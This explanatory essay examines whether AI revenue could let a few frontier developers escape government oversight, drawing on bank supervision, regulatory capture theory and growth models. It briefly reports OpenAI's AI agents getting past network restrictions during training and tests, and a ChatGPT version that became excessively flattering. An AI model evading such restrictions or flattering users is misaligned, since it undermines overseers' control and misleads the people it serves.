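# Could AI profits let a few developers outgrow public oversight?

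## What it would mean for a company to outgrow public oversight

A small number of companies, which writers on artificial intelligence (AI) policy call frontier developers, train AI models at or near the highest capability that exists. Customers and investors have given these companies very large sums of money. Public oversight is the ability of elected governments, courts and agencies to learn what a company does, set rules for it and enforce them. The debate is about whether the money could let frontier developers escape that oversight.

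Some writers argue that a few developers will earn or raise so much that they can buy political influence, hire scarce experts and shape the rules faster than governments learn to supervise them. Others expect competition to spread the profits among many firms and their customers before any developer gets that far. A third group thinks that states remain more powerful than companies, and that the greater danger is officials taking control of AI for their own ends. Stronger government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so, as Hadshar points out in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

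OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which first sold shares to the public in November 2026, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind builds Google's Gemini models, and Elon Musk's SpaceX builds the Grok models. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models. Microsoft and Amazon do too, but they matter to this debate mainly because they and Google own much of the computing equipment that other firms rent. In China, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish models that anyone can download.

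The US Securities and Exchange Commission polices what companies tell investors, and the Federal Trade Commission pursues deception and unfair competition. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tests AI models with their developers' cooperation. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the European Union's rules for general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and studies their risks. The US Federal Reserve's supervision of banks provides some of the best evidence on what it takes to supervise a large firm.

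### Revenue, profit, rent and capital

Suppose a company sells 10 million subscriptions to an AI system at $100 a year, for revenue of $1,000 million. It spends $700 million on electricity, chips, staff and training, which leaves a profit of $300 million. Its investors could have earned $100 million by investing the same money in another business of similar risk, so the company needs to make that much profit to keep them. The other $200 million is economic rent, meaning income above what it takes to keep a firm, worker or asset in its present use. Rent matters more than revenue in this debate because managers can spend it on lobbying, lawsuits and very high salaries and still keep their investors.

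Now a rival offers an equally good system for $80. If the company has to match that price, its revenue falls to $800 million, its profit to $100 million and its rent to zero. If its customers stay even at $100, perhaps because switching is a nuisance, the company has market power, which is the ability to hold prices above cost without losing customers to rivals. A chip supplier that knew its chips were irreplaceable could also take the rent by raising its bill by $200 million.

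Access to capital is the ability to raise money from investors and lenders who expect future income. Suppose that in its second year the company spends an extra $2,000 million on training a better model. Revenue stays at $1,000 million while costs rise to $2,700 million, so the company loses $1,700 million. Investors who expect the new model to earn far more buy $5,000 million of new shares, and the company ends the year with $3,300 million more in the bank than it started with. It can raise this money despite the loss because the price of its shares depends on guesses about all the years to come.

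Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses on record, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Some $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and the increase was recorded as a loss. The loss from running the business was $693 million. In November investors bought shares for a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Managers cannot spend all of that as they like, because Anthropic had by then committed about $895 billion, nearly all of it for compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term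 compute*.

### The five parts of public oversight

Written rules are only one part of oversight. After the 2008 financial crisis, staff of the International Monetary Fund studied why some countries had supervised their banks better than others, even though most had broadly the same rules. Elliott, Narain and colleagues (2010) concluded in *The Making of Good Supervision* that supervisors need both the ability to supervise and the will to act. IMF economists still used these two requirements in *Financial Stability Needs Supervisors With the Ability and Will to Act*, where Adrian, Melo and colleagues (2023) treated good supervision as being as important as sound rules and sound management. Ability can be divided into legal authority, information, expertise and money, which together with political will make five parts.

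Legal authority is the power to demand documents, set rules, impose fines and order a company to stop. Bank supervisors have a lot of it. Wills writes in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that they can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at any level, examine a product before it goes on sale and require changes. Wills would extend this to AI by forbidding developers to train models above some threshold of computing power unless they submit to supervision. Most outsiders who now check frontier models have no comparable authority. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), these outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

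Even with a legal right to information, an agency may not be able to get it, because the company may not have it either. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got past network restrictions between May and July 2026. Engineers noticed some of the traffic in May but understood its significance only after an audit in July. An agency that relied on the company's own reports would have learned nothing useful before then.

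Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, distinguishes two kinds of expertise. The first is technical knowledge, which agencies struggle to hire for. The second is knowledge of how a particular firm uses its technology and weighs its choices, which an agency would lack even with excellent engineers on staff. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes filling the second gap as regulators of banks and nuclear plants already do, by assigning officials to one company to watch it continuously and come to know it. Money, the fourth part, pays for those officials, for the compute to test models and for the lawyers when a company fights back.

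Political will is the willingness of ministers, legislators and officials to use the powers and resources they have. Elliott and colleagues thought it was the harder half to build. It takes a clear mandate, independence from day-to-day politics and a public that will support a supervisor who says no while everybody else is making money. It is separate from what political scientists call state capacity, a government's practical ability to do what it decides to do, because a state can have the staff, information and legal power to act and still decide not to.

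### Four ways to escape

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours even when others resist. On that definition, a company has outgrown public oversight when it can get its way against the government meant to supervise it. This could happen in four ways.

One way a company can outgrow public oversight is through regulatory capture, in which a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation normally ends up this way, because a few firms with a lot at stake will always organise better than millions of people with a little at stake each. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's later, stricter definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that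 regulation move away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identifies 27 patterns of corporate capture from news coverage of AI events. These patterns are good evidence that companies try to capture regulators, but meeting Carpenter and Moss's test would also require showing that a rule came out differently because they tried.

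Regulatory capture can happen without bribery, and Moss and Carpenter treat it as a matter of degree. Groups other than AI companies can also benefit from it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, lists lawyers, the healthcare industry and media companies among the groups whose income AI threatens, and these groups also have reasons to pressure a regulator.

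Out-resourcing is different because the officials still want to do their jobs. The company hires the people the agency needed, files more documents than the agency can read and contests each order for years. The rules stay the same, but the agency is less able to enforce them. Out-resourcing can also lead to capture, since officials who know they lack expertise will ask those who have it, and Dickinson notes that the dominant companies supplying the answers are hardly neutral. Dickinson concludes that legislators should write fewer rules for specific technologies and leave more to the courts. Wills worries about the same gap in pay and knowledge but wants an agency good enough to close it.

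A company can also move beyond the government's reach. Governments regulate only inside their borders, while developers compete worldwide. A developer can also escape rules without leaving the country by keeping its best model for internal use, where rules for public releases do not apply. Wills argues for supervisors partly because they could find out about such systems. In the extreme case Hadshar describes, a developer with a lasting monopoly on advanced AI grows faster than everyone else until it owns almost everything, and today's institutions survive but cannot impose a decision on it. She calls routes of this kind quite speculative.

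Finally, a company can become too necessary to punish. Bank regulators faced this problem in 2008 with banks that were "too big to fail". Stead and Hobbs think a firm could resist governance if hospitals, industries and ministries all depended on its models or data centres. They report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google account for more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Governments could also come to depend on AI companies for tax. Hadshar argues that if these companies paid most of a government's revenue, officials would lose one of their practical reasons to look after everyone else.

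These need different cures. A bigger budget would help an outmatched agency and do little for a captured one. They also leave different traces.

| Route | What an observer would see | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Rules or enforcement drift again and again from the purpose of the law towards what the companies asked for, and drafts, meetings and job moves between agency and industry (the "revolving door") connect the two | A sound rule that companies happen to like |
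| Out-resourcing | Posts stay empty, inquiries run for years, and the agency accepts the company's own test results because it cannot run tests itself | An agency that has the staff and chose other priorities |
| Moving beyond reach | A valid order has nothing to act on, because the model, the chips or the profits are abroad or in a use the law omits | Ordinary expansion into foreign markets |
| Too necessary to punish | The agency proves a violation, then waives or shrinks the penalty for fear of disruption | A small penalty for a small offence |

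The capture row is the hardest to apply. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, concedes there are no agreed warning signs for capture. He suggests measuring regulation against the statutes legislatures have passed, because there is otherwise no clear way to determine "the public interest."

### Why size alone does not show a loss of oversight

Comparing a company's revenue with an agency's budget is a poor way to measure the imbalance between them. A company that sells ten times as many subscriptions to the same model does not produce ten times as many risk assessments for officials to read.

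Federal Reserve examiners spend more hours on larger banks, but the hours grow more slowly than the banks' assets. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a Liberty Street Economics post by Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend, describes this pattern. Slides from the New York Fed give the underlying estimate for banks with at least $1 billion in assets, which is that hours rise in proportion to assets raised to the power 0.62. The post says this means 62 percent more hours for a bank twice the size, but the correct increase is about 54 percent, because 2 to the power 0.62 is about 1.54. A bank ten times the size gets about 4.2 times the hours.

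The Federal Reserve might have spent fewer hours on its largest banks than they needed. Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend (2022) tested this in *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision*, using a model that separates how supervision works from supervisors' preferences and budgets. They found large economies of scale in supervision, but also that supervisors gave big banks disproportionate weight. When supervisors moved staff towards big banks after 2008, risk rose on average across all banks. A fixed budget therefore limits oversight even when large firms need fewer hours relative to their size.

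Suppose an agency spends $100 million a year supervising a developer with $1 billion in revenue, and does it well. If the developer's revenue grew tenfold and the banking figure carried over, the agency would need about $420 million a year to keep up. Its budget would fall from 10 percent of the company's revenue to about 4 percent with no loss of oversight.

The pattern for banks may well not carry over to AI developers. It measures size by assets rather than revenue, and bank examiners have had generations to work out their routines, while the routines for examining frontier models are new. The need for supervision also depends on risk, separately from size. In the same estimates, a bank with the worst safety rating received about 3.6 times the supervisory hours of an equally large bank with the best rating, so a developer whose next model was much more dangerous could need far more supervision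 without earning more revenue.

Developers and agencies also want the same few people, and a richer industry can bid up their pay. If the developer's tenfold growth tripled a qualified examiner's salary, 4.2 times the hours would cost about 12.5 times as much, so the agency's costs would grow faster than the company's revenue.

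## The case that AI profits will outrun the state

No single writer makes the whole of this argument. An economist, a newsletter writer, the head of an AI company and a safety researcher have each supplied parts of it, and together the parts form a chain:

1. A few frontier developers will earn far more than it takes to keep them in business. Competition will not remove the surplus, because some customers need the best model at almost any price.
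2. The developers will turn the money into influence and expertise. They will lobby, hire the specialists whom agencies need, and become the employers that officials hope to work for next.
3. They will use the influence to protect their income from rules, taxes and rivals. The protected income will then pay for more influence.
4. Governments will respond, but only after the gap has become too wide to close, or after something has happened that no law can undo.

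The conclusion depends on all four claims. If competition eliminated the surplus, or if influence brought in less than it cost, developers could grow very large and still answer to governments, as most large companies do.

### Why a few developers might keep the profits

In December 2025 the economist Noah Smith wondered whether AI would become a vital but low-profit business, like airlines or solar power. He had partly changed his mind by the time he wrote *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* for his newsletter, Noahpinion, in 2026. By then coding agents were earning a great deal of money, and Anthropic had just delayed the wide release of a model called Mythos because it was too good at hacking.

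A company that wants AI to summarise its meetings can stay with last year's model if it does the job well enough, but a bank defending itself against hackers can't, because the model it needs depends on what the hackers are using. Smith expects both sides to keep paying for the newest model they can get. Even if attackers never get the best models, defenders will still pay to have their systems checked with them. He expects the same in other contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as trading, lawsuits, fraud prevention and advertising.

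Suppose a bank expects to lose $50 million a year to criminals if it uses the second-best model and $10 million if it uses the best. It would pay up to $40 million a year extra for the best one. The only developer with the best model could charge nearly all of that, and most of it would be rent. If two developers had equally good models, competition would remove the rent. So Smith's argument gives a good reason to expect lasting demand for the best model, but the profit depends on one developer staying ahead. He concedes that if progress slows, fast followers, who match a leader's product some months later at much lower cost, may drive profits down.

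Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave larger figures for the same future in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei imagines AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the firms that build products on AI models together taking in about $3 trillion a year. Investors would value them at about $30 trillion, and some people would own fortunes well into the trillions. For comparison, he puts John D. Rockefeller's fortune at about 2 percent of US output at the time, or about $600 billion now, and notes that Elon Musk already had about $700 billion.

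The $3 trillion is revenue, and a whole industry would share it. The valuation is a better guide to profit. If investors paid $20 for each dollar of yearly profit, a value of $30 trillion would imply profits of $1.5 trillion, or half of revenue. They might accept lower profits if they expected revenue to keep growing fast. Either way, Amodei's scenario assumes that competition leaves large profits in place, which is what Smith tries to explain.

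### How money and political power feed each other

The economist Luigi Zingales described the political half of the chain before the debate about frontier developers. His 2017 paper, *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, describes a "Medici vicious circle", named after the family that ruled Florence, in which firms use money to get political power and use that power to make more money.

The circle depends on market power, not just size. In a fully competitive market, a firm has no money to spare for politics, and customers who dislike its terms go elsewhere. Zingales argues that market power gives a firm both the ability to influence politics and a stronger need to. The ability comes partly from money, but also from being likely to survive, because officials value the hint of a future job only if they think the company will still be there to offer it. During the financial crisis, he writes,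 job offers from JPMorgan Chase were believable, while those from Citigroup were less so because the bank might fail. A firm also gains influence over officials when few others employ people with their skills, as Zingales illustrates with nuclear engineers. People who can train frontier AI models are in a similar position.

A firm needs political influence because it fears that politicians will take its rents, whether for angry voters or for a rival industry, and larger rents give them more to take. Zingales thinks the danger is greatest when a firm owes its position to arriving first or to luck, because taking such rents does little harm to the economy. By this reasoning, a developer that leads because of better research has somewhat less to fear than one that keeps its customers because switching is a nuisance.

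Lobbying budgets are a poor measure of corporate power. In 2014 Google spent $16 million on lobbying, about 0.02 percent of its $80 billion revenue. Zingales argues that the strongest companies rarely need to pay, because officials already know that business may shun them after they leave office. He adds that we seldom see officials shunned because the threat works so well. That may be true, but it makes the theory very hard to refute, since both heavy and light spending would count as evidence of power. He also suggests looking at what companies get, which is a better test, although, as with capture, someone then has to show that the company's efforts produced the result.

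This circle can also level off. Suppose a company gains $100 million in rent, and the influence it buys with that brings in another $30 million. That $30 million brings in $9 million more, and so on, until the total approaches about $143 million. If each $100 million brought in $110 million, the rent would grow until something outside the circle stopped it. The argument that profits will outrun the state depends on a return like the second, or at least one high enough to matter, and Zingales does not estimate the return.

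He does give an example of something outside the circle stopping it. He thinks the industrial giants of the late nineteenth century upset the balance between American business and government, and that four decades of reforms restored it. He calls the right balance "goldilocks", with a state strong enough to enforce property rights but too weak to seize whatever it likes. AIER, a free-market research institute, objects that he overlooks the possibility that government could gain de facto control of corporations. The pessimists worry about how long the reforms took, since AI companies are growing much faster than the reforms advanced.

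Unlike Zingales, Amodei worries that if AI did most of the work, citizens would lose their economic leverage over the government while a few owners gained a great deal of it. This resembles Hadshar's worry about governments that depend on AI companies for tax. Amodei fears that this shift in leverage has begun. AI data centres already account for a substantial part of US economic growth, and he thinks this ties the government's interests to those of the technology companies. In his view, this has made the companies reluctant to criticise the government and the government strongly opposed to regulating AI.

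He also calls AI companies themselves a danger, though he admits this is "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). They control the data centres, know the models best and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of users every day, whose opinions they could try to manipulate. He doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders, can manage this danger.

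Some of what Amodei says weakens this case, however. Among those who might use AI to seize power, he ranks companies below China's government, democracies with strong AI, and other undemocratic countries that host large data centres. He says companies mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. He also reports that Anthropic's valuation rose more than sixfold during a year in which it publicly disagreed with US government policy. If a developer can do that well without political favour, the link between profits and political favour is weaker than the argument requires, at least while customers are eager to buy.

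### Why a response might come too late

Slow governments usually catch up, so pessimists need a reason to think that lost time cannot be recovered. The best one comes from outside economics. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI even after deciding that they must. Its publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warns of catastrophe from advanced AI.

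This kind of restraint would require states to ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips as they left the factory and restrict some research. They would also have to inspect each other, because few would hold back for long while a rival went ahead. Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such restraint much harder or impossible, and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, six difficult to reverse and four reversible.

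Most of the 15 have little to do with profits. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same AI capability with less compute, with estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times less each year. If a single consumer graphics card could one day train a dangerous model, no compute limit would help. A developer that had trained a dangerous model could not prove to a foreign government that it had deleted every copy, because training scatters copies across many chips. If the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, became public, people could run the model on hardware too small for anyone to monitor.

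The list also includes the growing influence of AI companies, which Barnett rates as reversible. The companies' leaders tend to believe in advanced AI and stand to gain enormously from it, so they can be expected to lobby against restraint, possibly with persuasive AI systems. But in the paper's table of how the developments interact, company influence and society's dependence on AI reinforce each other, and dependence is difficult to reverse.

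Lobbying might delay a law for two years, and in the second year somebody might publish the weights of a dangerous model. Even if voters later ended the company's influence completely, the model would still be on thousands of computers. The table doesn't directly link lobbying to such a release, so this goes a little further than the paper does, but it is the most plausible way for a temporary political advantage to have permanent results. It could happen without trillion-dollar fortunes if the delay came at the wrong moment, and people might not know when that moment was. Barnett finds no clear points of no return and therefore advises governments to prepare early, by tracking chips, requiring developers to report what their models can do, and perhaps stationing inspectors at the companies.

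Some of this advice is in tension with the fear of concentrated power. Barnett wants the chip supply chain to stay in a few hands, and would steer small buyers towards renting compute from large cloud companies, because governments can watch a few big data centres more easily than thousands of small ones. So the concentration that makes a company powerful also makes the company easier for its government to oversee.

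### The arithmetic of a race

Much of the case rests on a simple picture in which companies grow quickly and agencies grow slowly. Let a company's resources grow at a continuous rate g and its supervisor's at a continuous rate h, and let R(0) be the ratio between them at the start. After t years the ratio is

R(t) = R(0) × e^((g − h)t)

where e is about 2.718. The ratio grows whenever g is larger than h, and how fast depends only on the difference.

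The agency in the previous section spends $100 million a year to supervise a developer with $1 billion in revenue, so the developer's revenue is 10 times the agency's budget. Suppose, for illustration, that revenue grows about 65 percent a year and the budget about 5 percent. After five years the developer takes in $12.2 billion, the agency spends $128 million, and the ratio is about 95. The ratio doubles roughly every year and a half, so if a legislature doubled the agency's budget once, the ratio would return to its earlier level in about that time.

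That is a sound argument against one-off increases, but it does not show that oversight fails when the ratio reaches 95 or any other number. If the estimate for bank examiners applied to AI, the agency could keep up by growing at 0.31 a year instead of 0.50. An agency growing at 0.05 would still fall behind, and after five years it would have about 27 percent of the budget it needed. That is a bad shortfall, though much less dramatic than the ratio's rise from 10 to 95.

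The rates will not stay fixed either. At 0.50 a year, this developer's revenue would pass today's world output of about $100 trillion in 23 years, so its growth has to slow at some point. The agency's growth depends on the legislature, which could vote to raise its budget tenfold in one session and, in this example, cancel five years of the developer's growth. The legislature could also charge the developer a fee equal to a fixed share of revenue, which would make h equal g and stop the ratio from rising.

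Finally, the ratio measures only money, and some of a state's powers don't depend on money. An order to stop training costs about as much to write for a large company as for a small one, though enforcing it against better lawyers costs more. Still, the arithmetic shows that a government that does nothing new loses ground financially every year, and that the longer it waits, the larger the correction it will eventually have to make.

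### When growth itself speeds up

Both rates were constant in that example. In a more extreme version of the argument, AI makes the leader's growth rate rise as the leader gets bigger. Tom Davidson works through this idea for countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a post he calls speculative and tentative.

Countries have recently doubled their output roughly every 30 years, and two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. Davidson thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change this. By AGI he means AI that can do mental work and, through robots, physical work. An economy today can turn its output into more machines but cannot quickly turn it into more workers. With AGI it could, and the extra workers would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. He describes the result with a hyperbolic equation:

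Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting output and k is a constant. The equation follows from assuming that the growth rate is always k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If k is 0.01, an economy with a starting output of 2 grows at first by 2 percent a year, and one with a starting output of 1 grows by 1 percent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
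|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The equation gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so it can describe growth only before physical limits take over. The argument depends on that earlier period, when the leader looks only somewhat bigger for decades and then pulls away within a few years. A government watching the ratio would get little warning. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much, in which case none of this would happen.

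Davidson then raises objections to his own argument, two of which change it a good deal. One is that countries that trade grow together, so growth has to be compared between trading blocs. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded freely, they would form a larger bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away alone. Davidson thinks a leader in AI might reach that share, since Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution. Other countries also make things the leader needs, such as chipmaking machines. He accepts that cutting these countries off would be costly, but thinks a leader might do it anyway if its economy would recover soon afterwards.

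Davidson finds the other objection, that others would copy the leader's technology, fairly convincing. Followers can adopt in months what took the leader years to discover. If a developer sells access to its model, others can train their own models on the answers. In Davidson's example, an American AI system might teach German workers to build better robots using German machines, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to forbid many profitable sales by its own companies. He concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, and he is unsure whether any country would.

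### RAND's model of a lead that feeds itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the nonprofit research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) models copying and self-reinforcement together to see which wins. Copying has usually won in the past. Britain lost its lead in machinery and the United States its dominance in semiconductors, as a companion article with the same title points out. Sytsma calls the exception a decisive economic advantage, a lead that feedback keeps widening until followers can no longer catch up.

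The model tracks the gaps between two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware available to run it. When investment responds slowly, it also tracks the gap in other capital. Together, these gaps produce a gap in income. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use yields experience that improves the AI, and higher income pays for more hardware. The gaps tend to narrow as knowledge leaks out and the follower catches up in use and builds its own data centres.

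When hardware is plentiful, the contest comes down to two equations. Let x be the gap in quality and z the gap in use:

dx/dt = −ax + βz

dz/dt = ρx − bz

Left alone, the gaps in AI quality and use would shrink at the rates a and b. The number β measures how strongly wider use improves the AI, and ρ measures how strongly better AI widens its use. If a and b are positive, the lead grows without limit when β times ρ is greater than a times b. In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, a and b are both 0.2, so either gap would close fairly quickly by itself. But β and ρ are both 0.9, and the lead widens because 0.81 is greater than 0.04. In another case, where AI progress stalls, β times ρ is 0.005 and a times b is 0.0625, so the follower catches up. If a is negative, better AI directly speeds up further AI improvement, and the lead always widens.

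Nobody knows the true parameter values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random from wide ranges. The runs covered head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, and economies where investment responds quickly or slowly. In about 79 percent of the runs, the lead kept widening. In about half, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the rest of the widening runs, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer by the end. A longer head start made the outcome more extreme but barely changed how often the lead widened.

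These shares depend on the input ranges Sytsma chose, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. Sytsma drew the rate at which an AI lead feeds itself evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs, or some 2,500, began with a lead that was bound to widen. In the other 1,500 or so, the lead widened about 44 percent of the time, and only 82 runs reached the hundredfold gap. The ranges for β and ρ ran from 0 to 1 because, Sytsma says, no evidence exists to narrow them. The model is therefore good at showing which assumptions lead to runaway dominance, but it can't show much about how likely that outcome is. In the model, runaway dominance mostly requires AI that rapidly improves AI. The slower route, through reinvested income, rarely led to a hundredfold gap within 20 years.

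Sytsma also let the follower act against the leader once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest package, which limited both the leader's AI progress and its hardware, prevented a hundredfold gap in about 93 percent of the runs without self-improving AI, though there were only about 80 of these. With self-improving AI, it worked in about 12 percent. Starting earlier raised that to about 25 percent, and early action generally did more than stronger action taken later. Without self-improving AI, however, the strongest package worked almost as well after some delay. So a government should hurry most if it believes that AI is about to speed up its own development, though it may be unable to tell this from outside the company.

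### From countries to companies

Both models are about countries or blocs, while the question here is about a company inside a country. Davidson considers that case in an appendix to the Forethought post. He writes that a company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI, perhaps by automating its own research and then buying up most of the world's compute. Then it would need to own more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up. The world's stock is worth about $400 trillion, too much for the company to buy its way to half, so it would have to build machines that build more machines.

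Davidson generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of such machines and has nine months left. If they doubled every month, it would end up with $512 trillion and pass the rest of the world. But he estimated that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI. At that pace, $1 trillion would grow to about $1.7 trillion in nine months and take more than eight years to reach $400 trillion, even if everyone else's capital did not grow. He called the scenario unlikely but "surprisingly plausible", and later thought it somewhat more plausible because the company might by then have AI well beyond AGI.

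The other obstacle is the government, which Davidson expects to have strong national security reasons to step in, since factories on that scale can make weapons. The company would therefore have to keep lobbying and litigating as it grew. Elsewhere in the post, he argues that a country outgrowing the world need not fear that half of its own economy will break away and outgrow the rest, because its government could stop them. By the same argument, a government could stop a company from outgrowing the rest of the economy.

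A home government also starts from a much stronger position than the follower in Sytsma's model, which is already five times poorer than the leader when it acts and can only apply pressure from outside. The $3 trillion in revenue that Amodei imagines for the whole AI industry equals about a tenth of current US output, and this overstates the industry's share, because revenue counts the same dollar each time one company pays another. The government can tax that income, inspect the companies and forbid a training run. In the model, a tax would reduce what the leader can reinvest, which was one aim of the follower's strongest package, though its tools were much cruder. The model also treats the two blocs as separate economies, whereas a company's growth enlarges its home state's tax base unless it can move the profits elsewhere.

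Sytsma's RAND model assumes competitive markets without market power, so a bloc can pull ahead even if no company in it earns any rent. The United States could have a hundredfold lead while American developers compete fiercely and all earn low profits. The results therefore don't support the claim that a few firms will keep the money.

A company has some advantages over a country. Davidson points out that it can coordinate its staff better than a country can coordinate its businesses, so it would find it easier to refuse sales that helped others catch up. It could also escape oversight without half of the world's capital, because it only needs to stay ahead of one agency or of the legislature's willingness to act.

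That willingness is the weakest part of the comparison with blocs. The follower in Sytsma's model has good reason to resist because it is losing, whereas a developer's home government may be gaining. Its companies' lead brings in tax and investment, and perhaps an advantage over a rival country, and any limit it places on them could help that rival. The government best able to restrain a leading developer may therefore also lose the most by doing so.

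## The case that competition will spread the profits

The pessimists' argument assumes that a few developers will earn large rents for years. One reason to expect this is that AI might be a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that it is not. Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, take the dangers of advanced AI seriously and want governments to regulate it, but they think regulators should focus on problems other than market power.

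### What makes a monopoly natural

Economists define a natural monopoly by its costs. Let C(Q) be the lowest cost of producing a quantity Q. The market is a natural monopoly if, however two firms divide the output between them,

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model and $20 a year serving each customer. One developer could serve 100 million customers for a year for $3 billion, or $30 per customer. Two developers with 50 million customers apiece would spend $2 billion each, so the same service would cost $4 billion in total, or $40 per customer. Economists call costs subadditive when, as here, one firm can serve the whole market for less than several firms could.

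If the two developers sold identical products, each would gain by undercutting the other until the price fell to $20. At that price, neither would recover its training cost. Eventually one would give up, and the survivor could charge far more than $30 until another company was willing to risk $1 billion.

High fixed costs don't always lead to monopoly. Goldstein and Salib imagine a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. A second factory would be a waste, but if demand outgrew the first one, a new firm might build the next factory as cheaply as the old firm could. This doesn't apply well to AI, because the owner of a trained model can meet growing demand by copying the model onto as many chips as it can get.

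Their better argument is that the market is so large that a training bill of $1 billion does not shut rivals out. They put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, at roughly $100 million, and cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. Serving ChatGPT's users might cost $5 billion, and OpenAI expected more than $13 billion of revenue in 2025. If the market in the example above grew to 1 billion customers, one developer would spend $21 billion and two would spend $22 billion. The second developer would add less than 5 percent to the total cost, compared with a third in the original example.

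By the strict definition this is still a natural monopoly, because one developer can serve the market for 21,000 and two would need 22,000. That would remain true however many customers arrived, but the extra cost of a second developer would become a smaller share of the total. A price war could still ruin both developers. Goldstein and Salib respond that the products differ. Some people prefer Claude's manner or its code, others prefer ChatGPT, and some will pay for both. These differences let several developers survive, but only because each can charge the customers who prefer its product more than cost, which is a mild form of market power. So this is a good argument against expecting a monopoly, but a weaker one against expecting profits.

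### Why a lead might not last

Their case rests mainly on fast-following, where rivals soon match a leading model at lower cost. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost $500 million eight months later and $125 million after two years. They write that if the cost of laying railway track had fallen this fast in the nineteenth century, a rival could have built a second line within a few years and competed on price.

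The other reason is that performance rises very slowly with compute. Suppose, for illustration, that performance is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.1. Doubling performance would then take 1,024 times as much compute. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach 79 percent of the leader's performance while spending far less.

Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that outperformed GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million to train. Critics objected that this figure excludes the cost of research before the final training run. Goldstein and Salib reply that the figure for GPT-4 excludes it too, and that others can now copy DeepSeek's method without repeating the research. V3 came out about 21 months after GPT-4, not one year after as they say, and by then OpenAI had a slightly better model.

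Prices have fallen as their argument predicts. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) for o3, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August 2025. They argue that developers can charge monopoly prices only for what the newest model can do and free models can't. They don't say how much money that leaves, but it could be a great deal if Smith is right that customers such as banks will always pay for the best defence against hackers.

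In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman argue that a lead can sustain itself because the first successful product collects data from its users, improves, attracts more users and collects still more data. Goldstein and Salib answer that user data has lost much of its importance. Developers now improve their models mainly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to the right ones. Improvement then depends on how many good problems and practice environments the engineers can build. Too much training on users' preferences can even do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of ChatGPT became excessively flattering.

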